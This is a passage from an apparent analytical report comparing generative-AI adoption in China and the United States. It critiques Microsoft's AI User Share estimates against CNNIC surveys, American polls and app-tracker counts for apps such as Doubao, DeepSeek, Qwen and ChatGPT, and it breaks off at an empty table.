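AIport attributes Doubao's absence to Chinese services being built into domestic platforms that Microsoft doesn't track. That may explain why some of Doubao's use is hard to observe, but Doubao also has an ordinary website, which Microsoft could add to its list as it did DeepSeek's. Microsoft still wouldn't directly observe the many Doubao users who are on phones, but the same is true of ChatGPT's phone users in other countries, and the mobile adjustment is meant to account for them.

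The omission is large enough to change the result. Microsoft's researchers equated a 20 percent share with about 195 million people, which implies a working-age population of roughly 975 million. China's 16.3 percent share in the second half of 2025 therefore equals about 159 million people using any AI tool. Pekingnology put Doubao alone at about 170 million monthly users in late 2025. Some of Doubao's users would have been under 15 or over 64, and some may have been counted more than once because they used several devices, but one app can hardly have more users than all apps combined. Either Doubao's figure is much too high or Microsoft's estimate is too low, and the missing apps make the second more likely.

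How much Microsoft's estimate of 16.4 percent for the first quarter of 2026 understates AI use in China depends on the share of Chinese AI users who use none of the listed tools. Microsoft does not publish the data needed to calculate that share. If the rest of the method were accurate, the true rate would be 16.4 percent divided by the share of AI users who used a listed tool.

| Share of Chinese AI users who use only unlisted apps | Implied adoption rate, first quarter of 2026 |
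|---|---|
| None | 16.4% |
| One quarter | 21.9% |
| One third | 24.6% |
| One half | 32.8% |

China would match the American rate of 31.3 percent if about 48 percent of its AI users used only unlisted apps. If a quarter did, China would be level with Malaysia and Argentina and still well behind the United States. Billman's comparison with the United States would therefore hold after a moderate correction, but China would overtake India, which ranks just ahead of it, if as few as about 7 percent of its AI users used only unlisted apps.

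### DeepSeek's 89 percent

Microsoft put DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89 percent in its report on the second half of 2025. If the market means all AI apps, that figure is incompatible with every count of Chinese app users. QuestMobile, for example, counted nearly three times as many monthly users for Doubao as for DeepSeek in May 2026.

The figure makes sense as DeepSeek's share among the tools that Microsoft tracks. DeepSeek has few competitors among them, because Microsoft excludes Doubao, Yuanbao and Kimi, and American services are restricted in China. Microsoft doesn't say whether it calculated the share from users, visits or something else.

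If the 89 percent refers to users, then it comes to about 141 million of the 159 million people. QuestMobile's figure for the DeepSeek app in May 2026 was 130 million. The match may be a coincidence, because the dates differ and the first number covers working-age people on all devices while the second covers a phone app. But the numbers would also be close if Microsoft's estimate for China were mostly an estimate of how many people use DeepSeek.

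On that reading, AI User Share for China would depend on DeepSeek's popularity. A person who switched from DeepSeek to Doubao would no longer be counted, even if they used AI just as much. A person in the United States who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini or Claude would still be counted, because all three are on the list.

### From 20 percent to 15.4

The technical paper gives two different figures for China. In the text, the researchers report that AI use rose from 8 to 20 percent after DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, which made China the world's largest AI market by number of users. In the table of countries at the back, China's share is 15.4 percent.

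The figures cover different lengths of time. The 8 and 20 percent figures are three-month rolling averages. Microsoft's later reports give 15.4 percent for the whole first half of 2025, which includes the low months at the start of the year. For example, if the monthly shares from January to June were 8, 12, 15, 18, 19 and 20 percent, use would have more than doubled, but the six-month average would be 15.3 percent.

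A count of everyone who used AI at least once in six months can't be lower than the count for the busiest of those months. So if the share did reach 20 percent by June, Microsoft's half-year figure of 15.4 percent must be some kind of average over shorter periods. That would make AI User Share a stricter measure than its description as the share of people who used AI "during the reported period" suggests. This alone may explain some of the gap between Microsoft's estimates and surveys with long reference periods.

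Microsoft's estimate of 16.3 percent for the second half of 2025 is harder to reconcile with the text. Its researchers wrote in November that the growth appeared to be sustained and that DeepSeek was keeping its new users. Unless Microsoft changed its calculation in the meantime, the share must have been well below 20 percent for much of the year outside the peak, whenever that came.

One explanation is that many people tried DeepSeek while it was in the news and then stopped using AI. Another is that they moved to Doubao, which had more users than DeepSeek by the end of the year. The first explanation would support Billman's argument about weak demand, while the second would count against it. Microsoft's data are equally consistent with both.

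### Phones and limited data

The mobile adjustment matters more in China than in most rich countries. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that their data overrepresent desktop computers and people who use Microsoft products. They assume that these people behave much like everyone else, but write that this "may not always hold true".

Microsoft's adjustment for phone use could be wrong in two ways. First, Chinese people may prefer phones more strongly for AI than for the web in general. For instance, Yuanbao takes part in group chats and Qwen orders meals, which both suit a phone better than an office computer. In the invented country above, Microsoft added 150 phone users because phone traffic was 1.5 times computer traffic. If people were four times as likely to use AI on a phone as on a computer, the right number would be 400.

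The cap can cause a similar shortfall even when AI use follows web traffic. If phone traffic were four times computer traffic and the cap were two, Microsoft would add 200 phone users in that country when it really had 400.

Microsoft's estimate could also be too high, because it applies computer owners' rate of AI use to people who own only a phone. Computer owners tend to be better educated and to work in offices, so they probably use AI more. Without data on phones, there is no way to know which error is larger. The researchers suggest adding figures from companies that track mobile apps and web traffic.

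Microsoft's data for China are also less complete than its data for most other large countries. It had no consolidated data for China, Russia or Iran, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), and it only partly captured the use of Apple devices in all countries. Microsoft does give China its own estimate, whereas it uses the same regional average for Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda.

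Blending may also have affected China's estimate. If few Chinese users share their data, Microsoft would have moved the estimate towards the global average, which would partly explain why the two matched exactly in late 2025. Microsoft's reports don't give the proportion of Chinese users who share data, so this is only a suspicion. Even without blending, China's own figure makes up close to a fifth of the average, because China has close to a fifth of the world's working-age people, and this also brings the two numbers closer together.

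Limited data alone don't explain why China's figure has grown so little, since Iran's share rose by 1.9 points in the first quarter of 2026 and Russia's by 1.5. Russia is a useful comparison because, like China, it has popular domestic AI products and limited access to American ones. But Microsoft's list includes Alice and GigaChat, the assistants of the Russian companies Yandex and Sberbank, so Russians who use a local product are more likely to be counted than Chinese users of local products.

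### The quarter of the holiday campaigns

The companies spent billions of yuan promoting their AI apps in February 2026, and Microsoft's estimate for China rose by 0.1 points that quarter, the smallest gain in its table. The next smallest was 0.4 points, in Ukraine, Syria and Papua New Guinea. A gain of 0.1 points is about 1 million people, but because Microsoft rounds its figures, the real change in its estimate could have been anywhere from near zero to nearly 2 million.

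The campaigns may have attracted almost no one who wasn't already using AI. AI User Share counts people, so a DeepSeek user who opened Qwen to get a free milk tea did not raise it. China may also have had less room for growth than other Asian countries. Microsoft credits much of the rise in Japan and South Korea to AI's better performance in their languages. People in China already had domestic models that worked well in Chinese, so they may have gained less from such improvements.

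However, Microsoft's data captured almost none of the campaign activity, because people collected red packets and ordered drinks on phones. Doubao and Yuanbao were also not on the list. The nine-day holiday took office workers away from their computers, and some may have fallen below the 90-minute threshold in February. Microsoft scaled up its figures to include phones using the ordinary pattern of web traffic, which would not have reflected a sudden rush to a few phone apps.

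The method could have missed many new AI users. Qwen gained about 250 million monthly users between January and February. If only a tenth of them, 25 million people, had never used AI before and stopped when the offer ended, the share of working-age people using AI would have risen by about 2.6 points in February. Averaged over the quarter's three months, the gain would be about 0.9 points, nine times what Microsoft reported. Either far fewer than a tenth of Qwen's new users were new to AI, or Microsoft's data left out most of those who were.

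Blending with the world average can't explain why China's estimate stayed flat. The world average rose by 1.5 points in the same quarter, so any weight Microsoft gave it would have pushed China's estimate up. If that weight was a tenth, blending alone would have added about 0.15 points, so the observed Chinese share must have been flat or slightly down.

A decline in DeepSeek's use would produce this result. Every rival was paying people to switch, and DeepSeek had far less money to keep them. If some of its users left that winter for Doubao or Yuanbao, which are not on the list, they would appear in Microsoft's data as having stopped using AI, even though they were trying a new app. Their departure could have offset the new users of Qwen and Ernie, the two promoted apps on the list.

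Microsoft could test this by adding Doubao, Yuanbao and Kimi to its list and recalculating the Chinese figures from early 2025 onwards, using records it may already hold. If the revised figures still showed almost no growth in early 2026, they would support Billman's claim much more strongly than the 16.3 percent she cited.

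## Surveys of users in China and the United States

Surveys can count people whom Microsoft's computer records miss, such as those who use Doubao on a phone. China's official telephone survey found that 42.8 percent of the population had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. American surveys from around the same time put use among adults at 49 to 64 percent. Part of this gap exists because the surveys covered different age groups. Among people of working age, China was probably less than ten percentage points behind the United States in the share who used AI at all. Americans may also have used it more regularly, but the evidence for that is weaker.

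### How CNNIC counts users

CNNIC has surveyed internet use since 1997 and publishes its results twice a year. The December 2025 figures come from the 57th report in the series, *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026).

CNNIC surveys residents of mainland China aged six and over by telephone. It draws separate samples of mobile and home landline numbers in each of 31 provinces and regions. In each city, it takes the number prefixes in use, adds four random digits to each, shuffles the resulting list and dials. This reaches people who wouldn't join an online panel, including those who don't use the internet. CNNIC then weights the answers to match each province's official population statistics.

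CNNIC does not state how many people it interviewed, but its margin of error gives a rough idea. It puts the largest sampling error for a percentage at 0.64 points, at 95 percent confidence. A simple random sample would need about 23,400 people to be that precise:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0064² ≈ 23,400

A sample drawn by province and then weighted usually needs to be larger. According to a footnote, the respondents included more than 10,000 company employees, which is consistent with a total of this size.

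CNNIC counts anyone who used a generative AI product or service in the past half-year as a user. A person who asked DeepSeek one question in August and never returned would still count as a user in December. CNNIC defines generative AI broadly, as software that generates text, pictures, sound, video or code. It does not publish the wording of its question, so it is unclear whether interviewers named any products as examples.

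The definition covers more than chatbot apps. Among users, 41.4 percent had used an assistant built into a phone or other mobile device, and 22.8 percent had used an AI plugin inside another app. But at most 14 percent of users were counted only because of the broader definition, since 86.0 percent had used a standalone AI app.

### From 249 million users to 700 million

The number of generative AI users in China more than doubled in the first half of 2025, when DeepSeek became famous. CNNIC counted 266 million more users in June 2025 than in December 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). Growth has been much slower since, though still fast.

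| Date | Users | Share of population | Gain over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | Not given |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 18.8 points |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 6.3 points |
| June 2026 | Over 700 million | Over 50% | Over 7 points |

The last row comes from a separate CNNIC report on generative AI, released in September 2026 and covered in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). It is less reliable than the other rows because CNNIC gave only round thresholds and 王 describes the total as a calculated estimate.

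Some of the September report also seems to repeat old data. CNNIC gives the same shares as in December, to the decimal, for people who use AI to answer questions, make images or videos, process text and prepare work summaries. A new survey would be very unlikely to match all four. But the share of internet users who had recently bought smart devices online changed from 39.4 to 38.7 percent, so CNNIC must have collected some new data.

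### One total, several rates

CNNIC's headline rate for December 2025 counts about 63 million children under six in the population, although the survey doesn't cover them. Excluding them raises the rate by about 2 percentage points, and also excluding the 216 million people aged six and over who were offline raises it by almost 9 more.

| Population | Size | Share who used generative AI |
|---|---|---|
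| Everyone | 1,405 million | 42.8% |
| Everyone aged six and over | 1,342 million | 44.9% |
| Internet users | 1,125 million | 53.5% |

The rate among Chinese internet users is useful for judging how well AI companies have done with the people they can reach. It is not comparable to the rate from an American survey of all adults, which includes people who are offline.

### What American surveys find

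American pollsters ask about AI use in at least three ways: whether people use it at all, have used it recently, or use it daily. The percentages who say yes differ by a factor of two or more.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for its report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49 percent said yes. In 2024, Pew had asked whether people had *ever used* one, and 33 percent said they had. The new wording is slightly stricter, because someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up could truthfully answer yes to the old question and no to the new one.

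NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran a survey closer in date to CNNIC's. In November 2025 it asked 1,090 adults how often they used AI in their personal lives, and 38 percent said never (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026).

In a Gallup survey of 23,717 U.S. employees, half said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026). Gallup carried out the survey from February 4 to 19, 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

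| How often | Adults, chatbots, February 2026 | Adults, personal use, November 2025 | Employees, use at work, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all | 49% | 62% | 50% |
| Weekly or several times a week | 34% | 37% | 28% |
| Daily | 24% | 21% | 13% |

The longest regular series comes from the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter since 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* counts anyone who says they use generative AI, for their job or outside it. The share rose from 46.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 55.9 percent a year later and 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

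Other polls find higher rates of recent use than these surveys suggest. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) reports that 64 percent of adults had used AI tools in the past month, in a survey that ended on January 6. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* reports a similar share for a single week in May, based on a poll by Edison Research. The share of people who used AI in the past month can't be larger than the share who use it at all, so the surveys must be measuring different things or reaching different people.

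The estimates differ partly because the surveys asked about different things. Gottfried and colleagues asked about chatbots, while NORC and Verasight asked about AI, which some people will take to include a navigation app or a smart speaker. In the Gottfried survey, 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, so counting them as users would have raised its estimate from 49 percent to at least 60 percent. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tried to avoid this ambiguity in an October poll by telling respondents at the start that an "AI service" meant a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Claude.

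American surveys by Pew and Verasight, taken within about two months of each other, differ by 15 points, which is more than most plausible estimates of the gap with China. Whether China's lag looks large or small therefore depends on which American survey is chosen, with Verasight's producing the larger lag.

### What people use it for

People in China and the United States use AI for similar things, and finding information is the most common use in both countries. CNNIC found that 76.0 percent of Chinese users had AI answer questions, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 86 percent of American chatbot users searched for information. The share who used it to make or edit images or videos was 47.8 percent in China and 48 percent in the United States.

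Using AI for entertainment was less common in China, at 30.1 percent of users compared with 51 percent in the United States. The difference may be due more to survey methods than to actual use. Pew asked about each use separately, which tends to produce more positive answers than asking people to pick from a list, and CNNIC does not say which method it used.

Use of AI for work is harder to compare. In China, 32.5 percent of users had AI prepare work summaries, meeting minutes or presentations, 37.6 percent used it to process text and 10.8 percent used it to write or edit code. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) gives the first figure as 36 percent, apparently by mistake. In the United States, 63 percent of chatbot users with jobs used chatbots for tasks at work. The American figure covers any task and excludes people without jobs, while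 nearly a third of CNNIC's users are students.

A further 30.6 percent of Chinese users treated AI as a "life assistant", the category closest to what Alibaba was promoting over the holiday. This use was already about as common as entertainment two months before Alibaba's free milk tea giveaway.

### Comparing people of the same age

Unlike the American surveys, CNNIC includes children in its rate, which affects the comparison because people under 20 make up 26.4 percent of China's AI users. CNNIC doesn't publish a rate for adults, but its other figures are enough to work out a range for it.

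Between 49 and 55 percent of people aged 20 to 59 in China used AI. This age group made up 68.5 percent of AI users, or 412 million people, and 66.4 percent of internet users, or 747 million. Another 100 million people aged 6 to 59 were offline, so the total population aged 20 to 59 was between 747 million, if all of those offline were children, and about 847 million, if none were. The true adoption rate is probably nearer 49 percent, since most of the offline people under 60 were likely adults.

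The same method gives a rate of between 39 and 43 percent for everyone aged 20 and over.

| Group | China, second half of 2025 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Working age | 49–55% (aged 20–59) | 56% (aged 18–64, late 2025) |
| All adults | 39–43% (aged 20 and over) | 49% (chatbots, February 2026) or 62% (personal use of AI, November 2025) |

China was therefore between 1 and 7 points behind the United States in the working-age comparison, and between 6 and 23 points behind among all adults. The working-age comparison is better because Bick et al. and CNNIC both ask specifically about using generative AI, for any purpose.

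The comparison is still imperfect. CNNIC counts anyone who used AI once in six months, whereas Bick and colleagues ask "Do you use Generative AI?", and someone who had used it only once in that time might say no. This difference raises China's rate relative to the American one. The American age range also includes people aged 60 to 64, who would lower China's rate if added, and people aged 18 and 19, who would raise it. The American survey is online, so it may miss people who rarely use the internet, which would raise the American rate. A gap of 5 to 10 points seems a fair estimate, though it rests on rounded figures from surveys with different designs.

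The gap has also narrowed in these surveys. In late 2024 the rate that Bick and colleagues found for working-age Americans was 29 points higher than CNNIC's rate for the whole Chinese population. The difference fell to 15 points by mid-2025, 13 by the end of that year and less than 12 by mid-2026. The size of the gap isn't informative because the surveys cover different populations, but the trend is, because each survey covers the same population every time. In Microsoft's estimates, however, the American lead grew from 11 points in early 2025 to 15 in early 2026.

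The gap in working-age use between China and the United States may have closed by mid-2026. If the age mix of CNNIC's users had not changed since December, 700 million users would mean that between 57 and 64 percent of people in China aged 20 to 59 used generative AI, a range that includes the American rate of 61.8 percent. But the 700 million figure is the least reliable in CNNIC's series, and the age mix was already changing as people over 40 took up AI.

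These survey rates also support the criticism of Microsoft's list of tools. Microsoft's estimates for late 2025 were about half the survey rate in the United States but only about a third of the survey rate in China, as one would expect if many Chinese users were on apps Microsoft didn't track.

### The trouble with online panels

CNNIC interviews people only in China, and the American surveys cover only the United States, so this comparison has to combine separate questionnaires. An international poll using the same question in both countries would remove the differences in wording, but such polls usually recruit respondents online, which creates a larger error in China than in the United States.

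An online panel leaves out the fifth of China's population that is offline and tends to attract people who live in cities and are comfortable with computers. According to CNNIC, 85.1 percent of urban residents use the internet, compared with 69.5 percent of rural residents. Among internet users, 57.8 percent in cities were proficient in at least one of the digital skills CNNIC asked about, such as installing software, compared with 33.2 percent in the countryside.

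Suppose 50 percent of city residents and 27 percent of rural residents use AI. If two-thirds of the population lives in cities, the true rate is about 42 percent. The estimate from a panel with nine-tenths of its members in cities would be about 48 percent, even if the members were otherwise typical of their areas. If they were also better educated than their neighbours, the estimate would be higher still.

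Weighting an online survey can correct the balance between urban and rural respondents, but villagers who answer online surveys for small rewards still differ from those who have never been online. American panels have this problem too. Pew reduces it by recruiting its panel offline and interviewing some members by telephone, though only 3 percent of the people it originally approached answered the February survey. If an online poll of both countries found more AI use in China than in the United States, it would therefore show mainly that connected, urban Chinese people use AI a great deal.

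### How regularly people use it

Even if similar shares of people in China and the United States use AI, Americans might use it far more often. CNNIC does not publish survey results on how often people use AI, but it includes QuestMobile data that allow a rough check.

People in China spent about 800 million hours on generative AI apps in December 2025. CNNIC reports that this was 510 million hours, or 176.7 percent, more than a year earlier. The average user of a standalone AI app spent 143.2 minutes on it that month, or less than five minutes a day. If the total and the average cover the same apps, about 335 million people used one in December.

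By contrast, 86.0 percent of CNNIC's 602 million users, or 518 million people, had used such an app in the previous half-year, so about a third of those 518 million did not open one in December. Some may have switched to a website or their phone's assistant, but many were probably occasional users or had stopped using the apps.

Even if all 335 million were adults, they would make up at most 32 percent of people aged 20 and over in China, while 64 percent of American adults told Verasight they had used AI in the past month. This gap appears much larger than the one in overall reach, but it compares recorded use of one kind of app in China with Americans' recollections of using any AI tool. Records tend to give lower figures than surveys in the United States too, as Microsoft's estimate shows, so an American count of recorded use of the same kind of app might fall far below 64 percent.

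Daily use gives a similar result. In Pew's survey, 24 percent of American adults use chatbots every day. To match that, China would have needed about 250 to 270 million daily users, or at least three-quarters of everyone who opened an AI app that month. That is unlikely, since only half of the chatbot users in Pew's survey used one daily. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which compares several American surveys, reports that only a quarter of generative AI users use it every day. With adoption at 62 percent in May 2026, that is about 15 percent of the population surveyed. China could have matched this if half of its monthly app users had opened an AI app every day.

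At the end of 2025, China probably lagged the United States somewhat more in regular use of AI than in the share of people who had tried it, though no existing figure measures the difference well. If so, Billman is right about habits but wrong to infer from Microsoft's 16.3 percent that most Chinese people of working age had not tried AI.

According to 王, CNNIC's September report found that the number of times people used general AI assistants and AI office tools had more than doubled in a year.

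### How far to trust CNNIC's figures

CNNIC's survey, like others of its kind, relies on self-reporting. Some people use AI without realising it and answer no, while others may answer yes to seem up to date. The survey also interviews children as young as six by telephone, which makes the answers less reliable. CNNIC's age figures imply that 78 percent of internet users under 20 had used generative AI, but it is unclear how well a seven-year-old, or a parent answering for one, could judge whether the child had used it.

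The stated margin of 0.64 points covers only sampling error, and other errors are clearly larger. Between December 2024 and December 2025, CNNIC found that the share of internet users who shopped online fell from 87.9 to 83.2 percent, a drop of 38 million people. Online retail sales rose by 8.6 percent in the same year. Fewer shoppers could have spent more, but a change in the question or in who answered the phone is a likelier explanation. A gain of six points in AI use over half a year could partly reflect similar errors, but the rise from 17.7 to 42.8 percent over the whole of 2025 is much too large to be explained by them.

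Definitions can also change an official figure considerably. The same report puts China's rate of internet use at 80.1 percent based on CNNIC's own survey, but at 91.8 percent in an appendix that uses the International Telecommunication Union's indicator and takes account of how other countries report it.

CNNIC is an official body, and the government wants AI use to rise. CNNIC's report presents the growth of AI as a success of national policy. The organisations CNNIC thanks for supporting the data include the industry ministry, the internet regulator, Baidu and companies belonging to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all of which would welcome a high number. Outsiders can't check the result properly because the report includes neither the questionnaire nor a response rate.

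There is little sign, however, that CNNIC fabricates favorable figures. Its 57th report shows falls in the number of people using search engines, online shopping, mobile payment, online education and online medical services, several of which the government also promotes. Its total of 700 million people using AI products of any kind over six months is also plausible, given that QuestMobile, a private company, counted 499 million monthly users of standalone AI apps alone.

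The low bar for counting someone as a user is therefore a bigger problem than the source of the figure. CNNIC's number is a reasonable estimate of how many people in China have had some recent contact with generative AI, but it becomes misleading when officials or journalists treat those people as regular users.

### Extending the trend to the end of 2027

The adoption rate has been rising by about 7 points every half-year. If it started from 50 percent in mid-2026 and kept rising at that pace, it would reach 71 percent at the end of 2027, just above the State Council's 70 percent target. If adoption instead grew by about 90 million people each half-year, the rate would be just below the target at that date.

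This is a calculation, not a forecast. Reaching 71 percent would take almost 1 billion users, or 89 percent of the people online at the end of 2025. Mobile and online payment, which Chinese people need for everyday purchases, had taken more than a decade to reach 90.3 percent of internet users by then. Generative AI would have to become almost as widely used in about five years.

Even 71 percent would not by itself meet the target, because the target concerns AI agents and devices and many people use only a chatbot. In December 2025 only 41.4 percent of AI users, or about 18 percent of the population, had used the assistant built into a phone or other mobile device. If that proportion of AI users held, 29 percent of the population would use one when 71 percent used AI. The 30.6 percent of AI users who used it as a life assistant would similarly grow from 13 to 22 percent of the population,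 but many of them presumably wanted advice and did not have it carry out tasks.

Other devices were no closer to the target. At the end of 2025, 26.9 percent of internet users in CNNIC's survey went online with a wearable device and 20.8 percent with smart home equipment, and some of those products would not qualify as "new-generation".

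## Counts of people using the AI apps

Just before the 2026 Spring Festival, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each had more than four times as many monthly users as Doubao, the leading Chinese app. Billman was therefore right that the top Chinese products have fewer regular users, but the totals for the American apps include users in most of the world, while those for the Chinese apps cover only China. Doubao had more users in China than ChatGPT had in the United States, though Doubao's users were a smaller share of their country's population.

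### How companies and trackers count users

App makers know how many accounts use their products because every request passes through their servers. Outsiders can't check the figures, and each company chooses which ones to publish and when. Alibaba, for example, announced that Qwen had passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its public beta launch on November 17, 2025. The Beijing News reported 72 million for January 2026. Alibaba may have included people who used Qwen on a website, and a count of phone app users would miss them.

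Research firms have no access to those servers, so they rely on panels, groups of people who let the firm record which apps they open. A firm works out what share of its panel opened an app and applies that share to all the phones in the country. The American firm Sensor Tower says it tracks 5 million consumers worldwide, according to Muppidi in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*.

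Suppose a panel has 100,000 phones in a country with 1 billion. If 15,000 of them open a chatbot in a month, the estimate is 150 million users, with a sampling error of about 2 million either way. An unbalanced panel causes much larger errors. Suppose half the population is under 40, and 25 percent of that half use the chatbot, compared with 5 percent of older people. The true rate is 15 percent, but a panel with 70 percent of its members under 40 would give 19 percent, or 190 million users. Trackers can correct for age by weighting, but not for traits they don't know about, such as how much people like trying new apps.

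Most published figures for Chinese apps come from QuestMobile, a Beijing firm. QuestMobile's *Company Profile* lists Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance among users of its data but gives neither the size of its panel nor its sampling method. QuestMobile has a conflict of interest because it ranks its own customers' apps, but those customers compete with each other, so overstating one company's figures would annoy the others.

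Sensor Tower's data is less useful for China, where most phones run Android. Google Play is not available on the mainland, and Sensor Tower (2025) excludes other Android stores and pre-installed apps from its download counts, so its *State of Mobile 2026* (2026) covers only Apple devices there. Even so, DeepSeek and Doubao were the third and fourth most downloaded AI apps in 2025, behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

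Some trackers count devices, so a person with a phone and a laptop can be counted twice, and a family sharing a tablet is counted once. *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* (Li, 2025) uses data from the Chinese firm iResearch, which monitors computers as well as phones. In that data, DeepSeek grew from 18.9 million devices in January 2025 to more than 100 million in March, and Doubao grew from 48.2 million to 74.1 million.

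### The Chinese apps before the holiday

No single tracker's published figures cover all five apps up to January 2026. The news site Parameter reported QuestMobile's monthly counts for September 2025. Particle.news' *Alibaba's Qwen Tops Global AI App Growth in November* gives November figures from another tracker, AICPB. A third tracker, Xsignal, estimated Qwen's users in the app's first 30 days, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba's Qwen app hits 40 million users* (2025).

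| App | Monthly users | Date | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 172 million | September 2025 | QuestMobile |
| Doubao | 168 million | November 2025 | AICPB |
| DeepSeek | 145 million | September 2025 | QuestMobile |
| Yuanbao | About 33 million | September 2025 | QuestMobile |
| Qwen | 18 million | November 2025 | AICPB |
| Qwen | 40 million | Mid-December 2025 | Xsignal |
| Qwen | 72 million | January 2026 | Beijing News |
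| Qwen | Over 100 million | By mid-January 2026 | Alibaba |
| Ernie | About 200 million | Before the holiday | Not stated |

Ernie's figure is not comparable with the others because it comes from inside Baidu's search service. Qwen was growing very fast before Alibaba's tea giveaway, so the campaign did not cause all of its later gains.

Pekingnology (2026) reports that Doubao had 170 million monthly and about 155 million weekly users in late 2025, but does not name a source. The weekly figure is QuestMobile's for December, which KrASIA's *Doubao tops China's AI app rankings* (2025) also reports. The monthly figure could be QuestMobile's for September or AICPB's for November, since both round to 170 million.

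The two numbers therefore come from different months and possibly from different trackers. Together they suggest that 91 percent of Doubao's monthly users opened it in any given week, which would be remarkable, since Xsignal's figures for Qwen give 48 percent. But Doubao's monthly audience had probably grown by December. Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app* reports that QuestMobile counted 157 million users in August, 6.6 percent more than in July. If Doubao had kept growing at that rate after September, it would have had about 208 million monthly users in December, and the weekly share would have been 74 percent.

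Doubao was far ahead in QuestMobile's weekly figures. DeepSeek had roughly 80 million users, little more than half as many as Doubao, and Yuanbao and Qwen had fewer still.

Estimates of Doubao's daily users are much less consistent. The Chinese business news outlet 36Kr put them above 100 million in December, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's Doubao App Surpasses 100 Million Daily Active Users* (2025). AICPB's data, in Particle.news' *Doubao Tops 100 Million Holiday Users*, imply only about 25 million in early February, while Reuters figures quoted by Pekingnology imply 81 million on February 6. The lowest estimate is hard to believe, because with 155 million weekly users, it would mean that the average user opened Doubao on only about 1.1 days a week.

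QuestMobile's monthly count of DeepSeek users fell by only about 2.5 million between July and September 2025, so the people who tried the app early that year did not abandon it in large numbers over the summer. Doubao gained about 25 million users over the same two months.

Many of Doubao's new users probably already used another AI app. QuestMobile counted 499 million users of standalone AI apps in May 2026, 85.4 percent more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). That implies about 269 million users in May 2025. The total reached 287 million by September 2025, a gain of about 18 million in four months, which is less than Doubao alone gained in two months. Nearly 60 percent of standalone AI apps lost users in the third quarter.

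### ChatGPT and Gemini

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in early February 2026 that Gemini had more than 750 million monthly users, up from 650 million a quarter earlier. Fortune (2026) compares this with an estimated 810 million for ChatGPT in late 2025. Muppidi reports that ChatGPT had close to 900 million *weekly* users at about the same time. An app can't have more weekly than monthly users, so the 810 million estimate is probably too low or slightly out of date.

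Doubao had about a fifth of ChatGPT's monthly users and about a sixth of its weekly users, so The Wire China's statement about regular users is correct by either measure.

These totals count users worldwide, so they are not American adoption rates. ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are more than two and a half times the US population of about 340 million. More than half of its active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A rise in the worldwide total may not reflect any change in the United States. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* suggests growth might be slower in saturated markets such as the United States and faster elsewhere.

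ChatGPT also has a far larger potential market. Its 810 million users were equal to 12 percent of the about 6.8 billion people who live outside China, and Doubao's 172 million users were equal to 12 percent of China's population. By this rough measure, the two apps were equally popular where people could use them, although ChatGPT's market includes many poor countries where people lack internet access.

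In the United States alone, ChatGPT had 72.9 million unique visitors in January 2026, up from 41.5 million a year earlier, according to Comscore data cited in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT nearly doubled its audience in 12 months* (2026). That is less than half of Doubao's audience in China, but it equals 21 percent of the American population.

Comscore's *AI Assistants Head Into 2026 on a High Note* (2026) gives 83.0 million visitors on computers and 54.3 million on mobile devices for all AI assistants combined in December 2025, apparently for the United States only. The total was between 83 million people, if every mobile visitor also used a computer, and 137 million, if none did. That is 24 to 40 percent of the American population.

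QuestMobile's figure of 287 million users in China for September is 20 percent of the population. CNNIC's figures on time spent in AI apps imply 335 million users in December, or 24 percent. The American lead in December could therefore have been anywhere from almost nothing to 16 percentage points. The Chinese figures leave out people who used AI only through a website, so the lead was probably smaller than 16 points.

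Sensor Tower's much higher American figure, more than 200 million users at the end of 2025, adds together the audiences of ten services, so it counts people who use several of them more than once. In China, QuestMobile's September figures for Doubao, DeepSeek and Yuanbao add up to 350 million, at least 63 million more than the number of people who used at least one of the three apps.

### A check on Microsoft's estimate

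Microsoft's estimate of 16.3 percent for the second half of 2025 comes to about 159 million people, using the population figure implied in *Measuring AI Diffusion* by Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025). Doubao alone had almost that many users in one week of December.

QuestMobile's count of 287 million standalone app users is a stronger test because it covers the whole market and should count people with several apps only once. Some of those users were outside Microsoft's age range. If 68.5 percent were aged 20 to 59, as among CNNIC's AI users, that group numbered 197 million, or 20 percent of the working-age population. This estimate is cautious because it leaves out users aged 15 to 19 and 60 to 64.

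If Microsoft's estimate is right, QuestMobile's count is too high by about a quarter. That could happen if many people used AI apps on two phones and QuestMobile counted both. However, Microsoft's total should also include people who use AI only on a computer, which makes the gap harder to explain.

Microsoft's estimate for the United States is also lower than app counts suggest. At 28.3 percent of a working-age population of roughly 220 million, it implies about 62 million users, fewer than Comscore counted for ChatGPT alone.

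| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
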